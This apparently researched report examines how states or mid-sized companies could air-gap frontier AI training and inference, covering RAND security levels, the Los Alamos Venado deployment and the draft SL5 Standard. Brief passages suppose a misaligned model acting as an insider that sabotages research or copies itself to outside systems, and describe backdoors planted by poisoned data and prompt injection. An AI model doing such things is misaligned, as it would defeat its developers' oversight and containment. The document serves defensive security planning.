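# Physically Air-Gapping AGI Development: What a State or a Mid-Sized Company Could Achieve

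## What is an air gap, and what would it protect in an AGI project?

An air gap separates a computer system from every outside network, so that data enters or leaves only when a person carries it across. Organisations in defence, finance and health care use air gaps for systems that are too sensitive to expose. In the past few years, security specialists have discussed air-gapping the sites where companies train frontier models, the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. Any foreign intelligence service would want to steal a model that approached artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly human-level ability across most intellectual work, and many of these specialists doubt that a site with an internet connection could keep such a service out. Whether a state or a mid-sized company could do all the work behind an air gap depends on what the gap has to protect, and from whom.

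### The definition and its looser uses

The usual technical definition of an air gap comes from the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It describes a boundary between two systems that have no physical connection and no automated logical connection, so data moves between them only by hand and under human control. Its example is two computers on opposite sides of a room, with a person carrying a disk from one to the other.

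NIST's *Glossary* collects wording from many publications and warns readers not to treat it as official. The first condition in this definition rules out only physical connections, so a laptop with its Wi-Fi on can pass it and fail only the second. *Definition of "Air Gapped"* (Josefowitz, 2022) quotes Ben Wilson's proposal, made on a network security mailing list, to add the words "or wirelessly". From here on, this report uses the term in that stricter sense, meaning that the system has no network link of any kind to the outside and data crosses only by deliberate manual transfer.

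Vendors are more relaxed. IBM's *What is an air gap?* counts "logical" and "cloud" air gaps beside physical ones, while conceding that they give less robust security, and Danielson (2025), in *What is Air Gap Security?*, also allows for logical isolation. Four weaker arrangements often borrow the name. From the strongest to the weakest, they are roughly these:

- A one-way link lets data pass in a single direction. NIST's *one-way transfer device* describes a mechanism, usually in hardware, that enforces this, and engineers commonly call it a data diode. A diode that points inward lets updates in and nothing out, but malicious software can arrive with the updates.
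- A logically isolated network shares cables, switches or servers with other networks and relies on configuration or encryption to keep the traffic apart. One wrong setting can join them.
- A private cloud reserves machines for one customer. Staff still reach them over a network, and the operator often manages them remotely, so stolen credentials may be enough.
- A firewalled network has a live outside connection and a filter that decides what may pass. The filter is itself software, with flaws of its own.

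The order is only a rule of thumb, since a well-run private cloud can be safer than a badly configured isolated network.

Even people who write about AI security use "air gap" loosely. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) drafts requirements for AI sites that must withstand the best-resourced spies. It describes the network as air-gapped from external networks, yet allows it to span several distant facilities joined by encrypted lines. Those lines run through territory the operator does not control, and the draft lists as an open question whether anyone can secure them against a state. A single site with no line out is a stricter case and easier to reason about.

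### What an attacker could want

An AGI development site consists of accelerators (chips, such as GPUs, that do the arithmetic for training and running models), storage, the internal networks that connect them, offices, and the staff who train, test and improve the model. Each of these parts is vulnerable to different kinds of attack.

The storage servers and accelerators hold the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the US research organisation RAND, concentrated on the weights because a single file of them contains nearly everything expensive about a model. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. To run a stolen model, a thief would need only its architecture, which the weights may reveal, and computing time, which RAND put at less than half a cent per thousand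 tokens (about 750 words). The thief could also remove the safeguards and distribute the unrestricted model at scale. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) lists this danger alongside the commercial loss.

Weights are also the easiest valuable asset to guard. They run to terabytes, they can be kept in a few places, and most people who use a model don't need access to the weights themselves.

Algorithmic insights are the methods and know-how behind a model, and they are found in offices, code repositories and researchers' heads. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND study by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), includes anything from a new architecture to a way of cleaning data or a cheaper way to run a finished model. It reports that, for language models evaluated between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every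 eight months. It also notes that stolen weights give the thief a working model at once, whereas a stolen insight improves every later model the thief builds, provided the thief has the chips, data and engineers to use it. An air gap can't stop someone from passing on an insight in conversation, and some of the most valuable ones are short enough to share that way.

Tampering is a greater danger to training data than theft. Developers scrape much of the data from public sources or buy it from aggregators, so RAND saw less point in guarding against theft. Thiergart and colleagues count both inputs and outputs among the assets to protect. An attacker could use poisoned inputs to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a chosen trigger switches on, or use enough outputs to train an imitation of the model. A backdoor would let an outsider exert some control over the model's behaviour without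 stealing it. Since a training site must take in data from somewhere, an air gap slows data poisoning but does not prevent it.

An attacker may also want to stop the work or make it go wrong slowly. In *Security*, a talk on data centre security, Thiergart (2025) argued that this is why protection matters even if a rival has caught up and has nothing left to steal. She reasoned that once AI systems do much of the research on their successors, progress could become so fast that a developer who lost a few weeks to sabotage might never recover. This argument relies on a contested forecast of how much automated research would speed up progress, but rivals have reason to delay each other in any close race. An attacker can carry out some kinds of sabotage without a data connection, by damaging the power supply or the cooling.

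The model itself is another possible adversary. Thiergart and colleagues treat a misaligned model, one whose aims diverge from its developer's, as a new kind of insider that might sabotage research or try to copy itself to outside systems. They expect defences against states to cover much of this risk, but their draft contains no measures specific to it.

### Attackers and security levels

RAND's 2024 study also introduced two scales that much of the later discussion relies on. An operational capacity (OC) class describes the resources behind a single operation. The security level (SL) with the same number describes a system meant to withstand operations of that class.

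| Class | Resources behind one operation | Typical attackers | Matching security level |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Hobbyists | SL1: likely stops amateur attempts |
| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers | SL2: likely stops most opportunistic attacks |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with less money but real access | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3: likely stops syndicates or insiders |
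| OC4 | 100 people from several professions, a year, up to $10 million, plus state infrastructure | State-sponsored groups, many intelligence agencies | SL4: likely stops most standard state operations |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion, plus state infrastructure | The most capable states, in their few top-priority operations | SL5: could plausibly stop most of these operations |

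The attacker's budget grows tenfold from OC1 to OC2 and from OC3 to OC4, but a hundredfold from OC2 to OC3 and from OC4 to OC5. The promised protection also becomes less certain at the higher levels, going from "likely" to something one could "plausibly" claim. The dollar figures make defences look stronger than they are, because a state reuses tools and access it has already paid for. RAND notes that one more attack costs such an actor far less than building the capability from nothing.

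Thiergart and colleagues design for the OC5 attacker, which they describe as comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art, spending years and up to $1 billion on the target and using infrastructure and access that a state has built over decades. Their SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that includes security staff from leading AI companies, wants those companies to be ready by 2028 or 2029 to put SL5 in place within six months of deciding to.

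In this report, a mid-sized company has about 200 to 2,000 staff and at most about $1 billion a year to spend. A single OC5 operation against it could have a budget of $1 billion, as much as the company's entire annual spending, including security.

RAND judges that nobody can defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state with off-the-shelf products and standard industry practice. Its SL5 benchmark therefore calls for keeping the weights, except in production use, on a network with no outside connection, along with many other measures, from guards to hardware checks. Isolation alone would fall well short, since RAND counted 38 ways to get at weights, including digital access to air-gapped networks. In 2024 it considered SL5 as a whole "currently not possible".

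It is uncertain how reliable the upper levels are. RAND built the scales from literature and interviews with about 30 experts, who largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed sharply on SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. No public experiment settles this, so SL5 is best read as a considered but untested design target.

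### Three tasks that need different kinds of isolation

People who speak of "air-gapped AI" may mean any of three undertakings, which differ greatly in difficulty.

Isolated inference means running a finished model behind an air gap. The operator carries the weights in once, users inside query the model, and little besides occasional updates needs to cross the gap after that. The operator has to protect the weights and any secrets users type in.

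Isolated training means producing a frontier model behind the air gap. The site needs far more accelerators than one that only runs a trained model to answer questions. It also needs a steady supply of data, software and replacement parts, each of which could carry an attack inside. The weights are created inside and must stay there through months of experiments, during which many engineers need some form of access.

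A secret research programme aims to hide its methods and results from outsiders, and perhaps its existence too. These can leak through its computers, but also through hiring, travel, conference talks, purchasing and former employees, and an air gap can't stop most of those other leaks.

Success at one of these tasks is little evidence that an organization can do the others. A ministry that runs a purchased model on a closed network has achieved isolated inference, but it may be unable to train its own frontier model on any network. A developer might also reasonably choose different levels of protection for different assets. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of SL4 for weights and level 2 for insights, if the developer thinks the weights are the more likely target.

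RAND lists the environments in which model weights need protection: training, research, internal use, service to the public over the internet, and installation at a customer's site. Only public service inherently requires a live outside connection, so this is where an air gap conflicts with ordinary business. A developer that kept its best model for internal use could drop that connection and might gain some security by doing so. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) states that an internal model is likely no easier to steal than a public one, and possibly harder.

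A developer that air-gaps its models gives up the revenue from customers. Thiergart and colleagues think this cost will fall as models approach fully automated AI research, because a developer would then earn more from the research its models do in-house than from selling access to them. If they are right, isolation will become more affordable at about the time it is most needed. A mid-sized company that depends on this year's sales would have to survive until then.

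### How secure leading developers are today

Outsiders cannot inspect a developer's defences, so the public evidence is thin. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts helped to prepare, found that security varies across the industry and may not be enough against sophisticated attackers. Some developers commit to protecting weights from crime syndicates and insiders, which corresponds to OC3, while others have made no public commitment. The report also notes that private companies lack the classified threat intelligence that governments hold.

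As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights, though RAND had already counted at least one irreversible leak, and arguably two, of a model that was among the most capable of its time. The lack of confirmed thefts is only mildly reassuring, because many of the national security experts RAND consulted said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew about had never become public.

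Thiergart noted in May 2025 that no developer states its security level publicly. She estimated that most frontier developers were at the end of SL2 and on the way to SL3, with perhaps a few advanced ones starting on SL4 measures and some well below the rest. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues wrote in 2026 that most frontier developers might already have the lower-level measures for protecting insights in place. If both estimates are roughly right, a developer that wanted an SL5 site would have to move up two or three levels, and the cost and effort rise steeply with each.

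Few developers will want to raise their security that far alone. Google DeepMind's safety framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), recommends only security level 2 for models that cross its first threshold for help with cyberattacks, on the grounds that society can adapt and that more security would slow innovation too much. For models that could automate AI research, it recommends level 4 despite the effect on innovation, and adds that the whole frontier field must adopt this level of security.

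## Which large computing and AI systems already run behind an air gap?

Governments have long kept their most secret computing off public networks, and since 2025 at least one of these isolated systems has run a commercial frontier model. The best-documented case is at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, which works on nuclear weapons for the US government. Cloud companies also sell isolated computing to defence and intelligence agencies. These precedents show that isolated inference works, but they provide much less evidence about isolated training. The largest commercial AI sites are also now hundreds of times the size of the Los Alamos machine.

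### Classified networks and supercomputers

A classified network is one that a government has approved for secret information. It has no connection to the internet, but it usually links many machines, often at several sites. The air gap therefore surrounds the whole network, and everyone with an authorised terminal is inside it.

*What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (Keating, 2026), written for Vox after a visit that January, describes the computing centre at Los Alamos. The room covers 44,000 square feet (about 4,100 square metres) and holds six supercomputers, with space for two more. Each machine can cost hundreds of millions of dollars and lasts three to five years, down from five or six. The centre also has a robotic library of magnetic tapes, which holds nuclear data so sensitive that the laboratory keeps it off any accessible network. In effect, the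 tapes have a second air gap within a site that is already closed.

The machines exist mainly because the United States stopped testing nuclear weapons. It conducted more than 1,000 tests between 1945 and 1992, and the laboratory now uses simulations and the records of those tests to check that ageing weapons would still work. A private contractor, Triad National Security, manages the laboratory for the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons. A company can evidently run an isolated site, at least when the state pays for it and provides the secrecy rules, clearances and guards.

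How much of this experience carries over to AI depends on how similar the sites are. Guo and Tomlinson's draft for NIST, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), divides both supercomputers and AI data centres into the same four zones, for computing, storage, user access and management. The computing zones are similar, with many processors working in parallel over a fast internal network. AI data centres pack in more accelerators and use less precise arithmetic, but neither difference makes them harder to isolate.

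A bigger difference is how much data is exchanged with the outside. AI data centres often take in training data from external storage and may share models and outputs with other organisations. Some models also look up documents or live databases before they answer, and AI agents may exchange data with external systems. For these reasons, Guo and Tomlinson give the access zone of an AI data centre a much larger role than that of a supercomputer. A weapons simulation that draws on records from before 1992 needs few deliveries from outside, so decades of running one in isolation are weak evidence that an AI developer could work the same way.

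### OpenAI's o3 on the Venado supercomputer

Los Alamos opened Venado, the machine that now runs OpenAI's software, in April 2024. Venado has 2,560 Grace Hopper superchips, each combining an Nvidia processor with an Nvidia accelerator, and another 920 superchips without accelerators (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025). The lab used Venado in its first year for open science, including research on new materials, treatments for disease and the resilience of the power grid. Mark Chadwick, an associate director, said the plan had always been to move the machine to the secure network (Los Alamos National Laboratory, *Venado's yearlong voyage powers vital AI science*, 2025).

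OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (January 2025) sets out a plan to work with Microsoft to install "o1 or another o-series model" for researchers at three nuclear weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, to share. The o-series models are reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. For the work on nuclear security, OpenAI promised a selective review of uses and advice on AI safety from its researchers with security clearances.

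According to Vox, OpenAI representatives brought the weights of o3 to Los Alamos in May 2025 in locked metal briefcases, accompanied by armed security. That one trip brought in everything the model needed to run. Neither OpenAI nor the laboratory mentioned the briefcases when they announced the project, so this detail rests on Vox's reporting. It is plausible, because a few terabytes fit on a handful of drives and a strict air gap requires this kind of deliberate manual transfer.

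The kind of network the weights went onto is less clear. Vox reports that scientists first used the system for a wide range of research and that Venado moved to a secure network in August 2025. The laboratory wrote on 15 May that the machine was already moving, and on 28 August that it had moved "earlier this year" and was now running o3. If Vox has the order right, the weights were on a less protected network for their first months than one would expect given their armed escort.

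Staff use the model as a chatbot from their desktop computers. Sandia is in Albuquerque, not far from Los Alamos, but Livermore is in California. Unless Livermore's researchers travel to New Mexico, a classified line must connect them to Venado. Venado would then be isolated from the internet but still connected to a distant site, so its security would depend partly on the encryption on that line, as with the SL5 Standard's network of distant facilities.

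Los Alamos National Laboratory planned to use Venado for work including studying how plutonium ages and helping guard against biological threats. Gary Grider, who runs high-performance computing there, told Vox that demand was overwhelming from the start and that he was surprised how fast people came to depend on the model. This suggests that isolation did not make the model too awkward to use, but it is little evidence of how much the model improved the research. The laboratory did not let the visiting reporter put questions to the model.

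The move cut off several open research projects that had been running on Venado, which is a large part of the reason for two new supercomputers, Mission and Vision. One will be used for weapons research and the other for less sensitive science. Vox expected both to start work in the summer of 2026, but NNSA (2026) said that July that only a first server would arrive over the summer, for testing, with full deployment expected in 2027 and 2028. Bennet (2026), in *NNSA, HPE, NVIDIA to Build 2 Supercomputers at Los Alamos National Laboratory*, gives the earlier date for Mission. An organisation can't easily use one machine for both open and secret work, and the replacements at Los Alamos will take two to three years to arrive.

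OpenAI's *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (December 2025) confirms that the company's reasoning models are running on Venado and announces a memorandum with the department on sharing information and planning further projects.

The arrangement also changes who controls the model. OpenAI cannot monitor an isolated copy remotely, as it can its public service, or switch it off. It has to rely on its cleared staff, the laboratory's own security and the need for a new delivery with every version. This gives the government some protection if it falls out with its supplier, because it could keep using the copy it had, although that copy would slowly fall behind the models available outside. Such a dispute is a real possibility. Vox noted that by April 2026 a feud between the Pentagon and the AI developer Anthropic had made such partnerships politically charged.

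### Disconnected clouds and the case for them

Google, Microsoft and Amazon sell disconnected versions of their clouds to defence and intelligence agencies. These run the usual cloud software on machines with no link to the public service, which makes them more isolated than an ordinary private cloud.

Specialist AI computing companies are now entering the same market. *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the two firms announced a collaboration in July 2026. CoreWeave, which rents accelerators to the biggest AI developers, will place its platform in Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities (SCIFs), the sealed rooms where US agencies store and analyse classified intelligence. Leidos, a defence contractor, will handle government accreditation, secure design and cyber operations, and will fit the platform to each agency's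 work.

This is still a plan, so it is not yet evidence that such a cloud works at scale. In Constantin's account, the scarce resource is clearance rather than chips, and even a company that already supplies the largest AI developers chose to bring in a contractor for the classified work. A mid-sized developer with no history of secret work would probably need similar help.

*Securing Intelligence* (Viggh and Tsagaratos, 2026), a paper from Lincoln Laboratory, a defence research centre at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, recommends models on isolated networks for defence, research laboratories and critical infrastructure. It notes that the provider of a cloud model can see everything its customers ask. It cites the leak of Samsung's source code through ChatGPT and warns that cloud models can expose training data. It adds that data protection laws, such as the European Union's, complicate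 handing sensitive work to foreign companies.

The argument is strongest on confidentiality. If a model runs on the customer's own isolated machines, its developer never sees the questions. Two of the other dangers they raise are harder to remove. One is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model will read. A document carried across the gap can still contain such instructions, although the model would have no network for sending secrets out. The other is hidden bias that could sway reports or executive decisions. A model trained by an outside company keeps its biases whatever network it runs on.

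Another difference is that Viggh and Tsagaratos want to protect a user's secrets from the company that supplies the model, whereas an AGI developer would want to protect the model from spies. The same isolated network can serve both purposes, but a buyer that cares only about its own documents has no reason to pay for the guards and hardware checks that protecting frontier weights would require.

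### The distance to the largest AI sites

Commercial AI sites are growing so fast that comparisons soon go out of date. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists Anthropic and Amazon's site at New Carlisle as the largest tracked as of November 2026, with about 1,037 megawatts (MW) of power for its computing equipment. Colossus 2, in Tennessee, followed with about 946 MW. For comparison, San Diego uses about 800 MW on average. The site figures count only power that the sites can already draw, and several sites are planned to grow much larger.

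Power is a rough measure because newer chips do more work per watt. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* lists Colossus 2, not New Carlisle, as the world's largest by computing capacity. A better unit for comparison with Venado is the H100 equivalent, the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a common AI accelerator. Venado's accelerators are from the same generation, so its 2,560 superchips equal roughly 2,560 units. Epoch AI has tracked the largest site in these units since August 2024. The last row of the table is extrapolated from its finding that the record has doubled every seven months.

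| Date | Largest tracked site | H100 equivalents | Multiple of Venado |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Google, Papillion | 80,000 | about 30 |
| September 2024 | Colossus 1 | 100,000 | about 40 |
| February 2025 | Colossus 1 | 200,000 | about 80 |
| June 2025 | Anthropic-Amazon, New Carlisle | 300,000 | about 120 |
| November 2026 | Extrapolated from the trend | about 1.5 million | about 600 |

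Both sides of this comparison are uncertain. Venado is the best-documented isolated AI system, but it may not be the largest, since a state has good reason to hide a bigger one. Epoch AI's database could also be missing a larger commercial site, because it relies heavily on satellite images and permits. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that the database covers 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. Even so, an isolated system would need to be several hundred times as large as Venado to match today's biggest sites.

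The rate of growth may be a bigger obstacle for a state than the current gap. If the record keeps doubling every seven months, it will grow about 35-fold in three years, the shortest working life of a Los Alamos supercomputer. A government that buys one large machine and runs it until it wears out would start near the frontier at best and then fall far behind. To keep up, it would have to expand the isolated site almost continuously and bring every delivery of new equipment across the security boundary.

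### What the precedents show about training

Running AI models on isolated computers is routine. Anyone can copy an openly published model onto a computer with no network connection and use it there, and Los Alamos has shown that a large institution can do the same with a leading company's closed model.

None of these cases is a precedent for frontier-scale training behind an air gap. OpenAI trained o3 elsewhere and brought the finished model to Los Alamos, and the CoreWeave and Leidos cloud is still only planned. Some smaller-scale training probably does happen behind an air gap, since Vox describes the records of past nuclear tests as training data for AI. But a laboratory that trains a model on an archive it already owns avoids most of the difficulty, because it doesn't need a large part of the public internet as input or months of experiments by hundreds of engineers who are used to working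 online. A state that had trained a frontier model in secret would be unlikely to announce it, so the lack of a public example is only weak evidence that nobody has tried.

Venado, an isolated machine that already exists, could in principle train a model that was at the frontier a few years ago. Vox puts its speed at about 10 exaflops, or 10<sup>19</sup> calculations per second, but that is a peak figure, and real training runs achieve only part of it. Outside estimates put the training of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, at about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. If Venado sustained a tenth of its peak, or 10<sup>18</sup> calculations per second, that run would take 2 × 10<sup>7</sup> seconds, or nearly eight months, with the whole machine doing nothing else. This estimate covers only the final run and leaves out the many experiments that come before it, along with the staff,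 software and data.

Staff may be the scarcest of these. Aric Hagberg, who leads computational sciences at Los Alamos, told Vox that the laboratory was not in a leadership role for the first time on a really big scale. For most of its history, it had built or commissioned the most advanced computing of the day. With AI, it has had to take a finished product from a private company, and the people who know how to make the next one mostly work outside the laboratory.

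## How would an air-gapped training site be built?

The most detailed public design for an air-gapped training site is the SL5 Standard, which Thiergart and colleagues published as a draft, version 0.1, in March 2026. It lists requirements but has no floor plans or budget, and it adapts 43 security controls, nearly all from Special Publication 800-53, the NIST catalogue that US federal agencies use. The draft covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings, specialised hardware and trained staff. The SL5 Task Force has left most everyday computer security to later versions. *Lisa Thiergart, Luis Cosio, Guy (SL5 Task Force)*, a project page from the research training programme MATS, lists a next version among the group's work.

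### From the outer fence to the shielded room

The site is a series of nested enclosures. Fences, building access controls and restricted areas form the outer layers, which give guards more chances to notice an intruder before he gets near anything secret. The Red Zone, further in, is where people and machines may handle protected information, and it must contain every computer with a network path to that information. A Black Zone has no such path. The two zones can share a building, so a company's accountants could work down the corridor from the Red Zone on a separate network.

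Red Zones follow parts of ICD 705, the US government's rules for building SCIFs. The walls, floor and ceiling form one continuous, soundproofed barrier. The draft forbids windows unless a safety code requires them, and any windows must stay closed and be shielded against radio and light. Pipes, ducts and power cables must pass through the barrier without weakening it. Radio shielding and power conditioning contain emanations, the unintended signals that can reveal what a machine is processing. The racks that process the most sensitive models need their own shielding, which must weaken radio signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion.

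People enter and leave through mantraps, small lobbies with interlocking doors and sensors that detect anyone slipping in behind an authorised person. Inside, all equipment is wired, and staff may not have wireless devices, cameras or microphones, or make video calls. When an alarm sounds, guards must respond within five minutes if secret material is in the open, or within 15 minutes if staff have locked it in approved containers. Staff cannot lock a hall of running servers in such containers, so the five-minute limit would presumably apply, and the guards would have to be at or very close to the site.

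The entry rule for Red Zones looks hard to apply. Only staff with the highest of five internal clearance levels may be in one without an escort, and two authorised people must be present at all times. Thiergart and colleagues intend the top level for the custodians of the weights, but they also require every workstation on the protected network to be in a Red Zone. An ordinary researcher would therefore need an escort at his own desk, unless the company cleared most of its researchers to the top level or persuaded the Task Force to relax the rule for offices.

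The draft doesn't require every site to follow all of ICD 705. Which parts a site should follow depends on whether the operator fears only the theft of weights and encryption keys, or also sabotage, a misbehaving model and the theft of algorithmic insights. Soundproofing, for example, protects a conversation about a new training method much more than it protects a file of weights.

The company also certifies its own building, through its chief security officer or site security manager. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether self-certification gives meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation. There is reason to doubt that it does, because a company in a close race would be inspecting itself when failing would harm it most.

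### The SL5 Network and the Weight Enclaves

The SL5 Network runs inside the Red Zones. Staff develop, train and internally use the protected models on it, and it has no connection to the internet or to the company's ordinary office systems. Researchers also use it to write code, try out ideas and work with less sensitive models. AI models that design their own experiments can run them on the network, on confined machines with few privileges. Code can run on this network before it has passed a full human review, because waiting for one would make research very slow.

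The weights of the most sensitive models are in Weight Enclaves, smaller networks isolated within the SL5 Network. All work that needs direct access to those weights happens there, including training, inference, fine-tuning and interpretability research (the study of a model's internal computations). The enclaves contain as little software as possible and run only what the organisation has tested and cryptographically signed. Nobody can write or edit code interactively there.

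This arrangement is a compromise between speed and safety. Researchers could hardly try anything if the whole network accepted only signed code, but a single piece of malicious software could reach the weights if the enclaves accepted any code. The design protects weights better than algorithmic insights, because a spy who broke into the wider SL5 Network would find research code and results without reaching an enclave.

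Thiergart and colleagues have not settled whether an enclave needs a rack, a room or a building of its own. A few racks might be enough for inference. But when a frontier model is trained, all the accelerators in the run work on the weights and have to be inside the enclave, which would then take up most of the data centre.

Each enclave has to fit in a single facility. A company can have several enclaves, but no network may connect them directly. Hardware limits how much data can leave an enclave per second, and a person has to carry larger transfers on encrypted drives.

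A courier carrying drives can move data as fast as a good office internet connection. A model with one trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes, so delivering it in four hours averages about 1.1 gigabits per second. The problem is the wait between deliveries. Guo and Tomlinson note that accelerators in a large training run have to exchange updates frequently, and in practice a single step often takes seconds. Two sites might synchronise by courier only once a day. Thiergart and colleagues mention daily exchanges as a speculative option for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), but they accept that training across several sites may be infeasible under their rules. If so, the power supply of one facility would limit the size of the largest training run.

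### One experiment, from the desk to the accelerators and back

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a new fine-tuning method would make the site's best model better at mathematics. She goes through the mantrap without her phone and sits down at a wired workstation on the SL5 Network. If she needs a dataset or software library from outside, automated tools first screen it for malicious content in a separate staging area, and a person reviews anything they flag.

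She writes the code and tests it on a smaller, less sensitive model outside the enclave. This part is quick because she can change a line and run the program again. Testing there also catches most ordinary bugs before they take up her time on the protected machines.

When the code works, she submits it for use in the Weight Enclave. The organisation tests it for security and then signs it. To sign a program, a computer calculates a short fingerprint of the file and locks it with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the fingerprint, and changing even one character of the file makes the check fail. A signature proves who approved the code and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the code is harmless. Thiergart and colleagues warn that an attacker might combine several approved operations to smuggle data out.

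The signed code then passes through a controlled interface into the enclave. Operations on the weights need the approval of two people, at least one of them a custodian. The accelerators check the signature before they run anything and are supposed to decrypt the weights only inside the chip. The researcher can't log in to watch the run or fix it halfway through.

Before any results leave the enclave, software inside it reduces them to a summary, for example test scores and a training curve. The summary is tiny compared with the weights, so it fits easily within the output cap. The fine-tuned model stays inside. If the scores look wrong, the researcher has to find the fault from this summary, change the code and submit it again.

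Some research produces far too much data for this approach. In a model with 100 layers and 16,000 values per layer, recording every value at two bytes each takes 3.2 megabytes per token. A record of one million tokens would take 3.2 terabytes, more than the trillion-weight model itself. Interpretability researchers therefore have to run their analysis inside the enclave, using signed code that releases only its conclusions.

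### RAND's 2024 benchmark for SL5

The SL5 Standard takes its name and the attacker it is meant to stop from RAND (2024), but RAND's benchmark covered only the theft of weights, not sabotage or the protection of research methods. RAND prescribed an isolated network for weights outside production use, with transfer rules that would stop even authorised staff from taking large amounts of data out of the room. Everyone who entered would be supervised, and software and hardware would come from in-house teams or exceptionally reliable suppliers.

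RAND also asked for eight independent layers of security, compared with four at SL4 and two at SL3, because states collect zero-days, software flaws that the maker doesn't yet know about. RAND points out that an attacker with 50 zero-days is a very different problem from an attacker with two, because he can use one on each defence. Suppose, for illustration, that he has an even chance of defeating any single layer. He would get through two independent layers 25% of the time, but through eight only about 0.4% of the time. His chances would be much higher if the layers weren't really independent, for example if one administrator had access to all eight or if several relied on the same faulty chip.

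The benchmark puts security above availability. If a critical system fails, for example, engineers are not allowed to connect an outside device to the isolated network to find the fault. RAND also rules out any backup method of recovering encryption keys. A company that lost its keys would also lose the encrypted weights, which may have cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train.

These rules would be harder to follow in a training hall than in a storage vault. Guo and Tomlinson write that hardware in the largest AI data centres fails daily and sometimes hourly, and that one failed machine can halt a training run lasting several weeks. Each repair would take longer at a site that has to escort outside technicians and keep their diagnostic tools off the network. The operator could compensate by keeping spare machines, which cost money, and by saving the state of the run more often, which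 takes computing time.

RAND had no ready-made solution for models in production. It recommended developing something like a hardware security module, a sealed device that banks use to hold encryption keys. The module performs calculations with a key but never releases it. An equivalent for AI would answer questions without releasing the weights. A Weight Enclave applies much the same idea at the scale of a data centre.

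### Why the feasibility claims differ

RAND considered SL5 out of reach in 2024, and the SL5 Task Force is aiming for 2028 or 2029. Yet RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) concluded that operators could already build an SL5 site with proven technologies. The three claims are compatible because they concern different tasks.

| Source | What the site has to do | Working conditions | Claim |
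|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | Keep weights from theft while the company also serves models online | Ordinary research and business continue | Not possible in 2024 |
| Thiergart and colleagues, March 2026 | Train, study and internally use frontier models | Code changes constantly and many researchers need access | Achievable by 2028 or 2029 if preparation starts now |
| RAND, August 2026 | Run a model that is already trained | Fixed software, limited connections, restricted physical access | Buildable now |

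RAND's inference site consists of strictly separated compartments connected by data diodes. For example, questions could come in through one diode and answers go out through another. The rules for passing data between compartments are formally verified, meaning mathematically proved to behave as specified. RAND also wants the most important components to be formally verified, and it limits the number of features so that there is less to prove.

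Formal verification suits a small design that never changes, because a proof covers one exact design and takes far more effort to write than the program itself. A device that checks and forwards short messages is small enough to verify. The software for training a frontier model includes large libraries that many outside groups maintain, and researchers change their own part of it every day, so any proof would be out of date almost at once. A proof also can't cover behaviour that the specification leaves out, such as the chip's heat or radio noise.

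The training site has further problems that an inference site mostly avoids. It has to take in huge amounts of outside data, and Thiergart and colleagues concede that no method reliably detects data poisoned by a sophisticated attacker. A site might therefore meet the target for keeping its weights secret but not for keeping its training data clean. Thiergart and colleagues also want security features that current accelerators lack and that chip makers need years to develop. The Task Force's date therefore depends on research and on suppliers that it doesn't control.

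Different tasks may explain only part of the gap between RAND's two positions. The 2024 benchmark avoided measures that needed new research, so "not possible" meant that nobody had yet developed the necessary equipment. Some of that equipment may have matured in two years. The 2026 claim is also limited, because "proven technologies" refers to the individual components. No adversary has tested a complete site, and RAND's next recommended step is detailed design and prototyping. RAND recommends such sites for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, but accepts that their constraints make them unsuitable for general use.

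### Is the SL5 Network truly air-gapped?

An SL5 Network confined to one site would meet the strict definition of an air gap. But the draft also allows encrypted lines to other data centres and to remote offices, such as one in San Francisco.

Whether a network of this kind still counts as air-gapped depends on whether the company owns or leases the lines between its sites. If the company owned a fibre that carried nothing else, no outside network would be connected to it, though an attacker could still dig down to the cable. If the company leased capacity from a telecoms operator, that operator's equipment would handle the encrypted traffic, and the site would have a physical link to an outside network. Guo and Tomlinson write that connecting several data centres means exposing internal networks to public infrastructure, where attackers can intercept traffic or insert themselves between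 the two ends. By that reasoning, a multi-site SL5 Network is a very well-defended, logically isolated network rather than an air-gapped one.

The draft's main defence is to put at least two encryption devices from different manufacturers in series on every line. An attacker who finds a flaw in one would still have to break the other. If the attacker had an independent 10% chance of breaking each device, the chance of breaking both would be 1%. But two manufacturers may use the same published encryption method or buy the same chip, so the real benefit is probably smaller.

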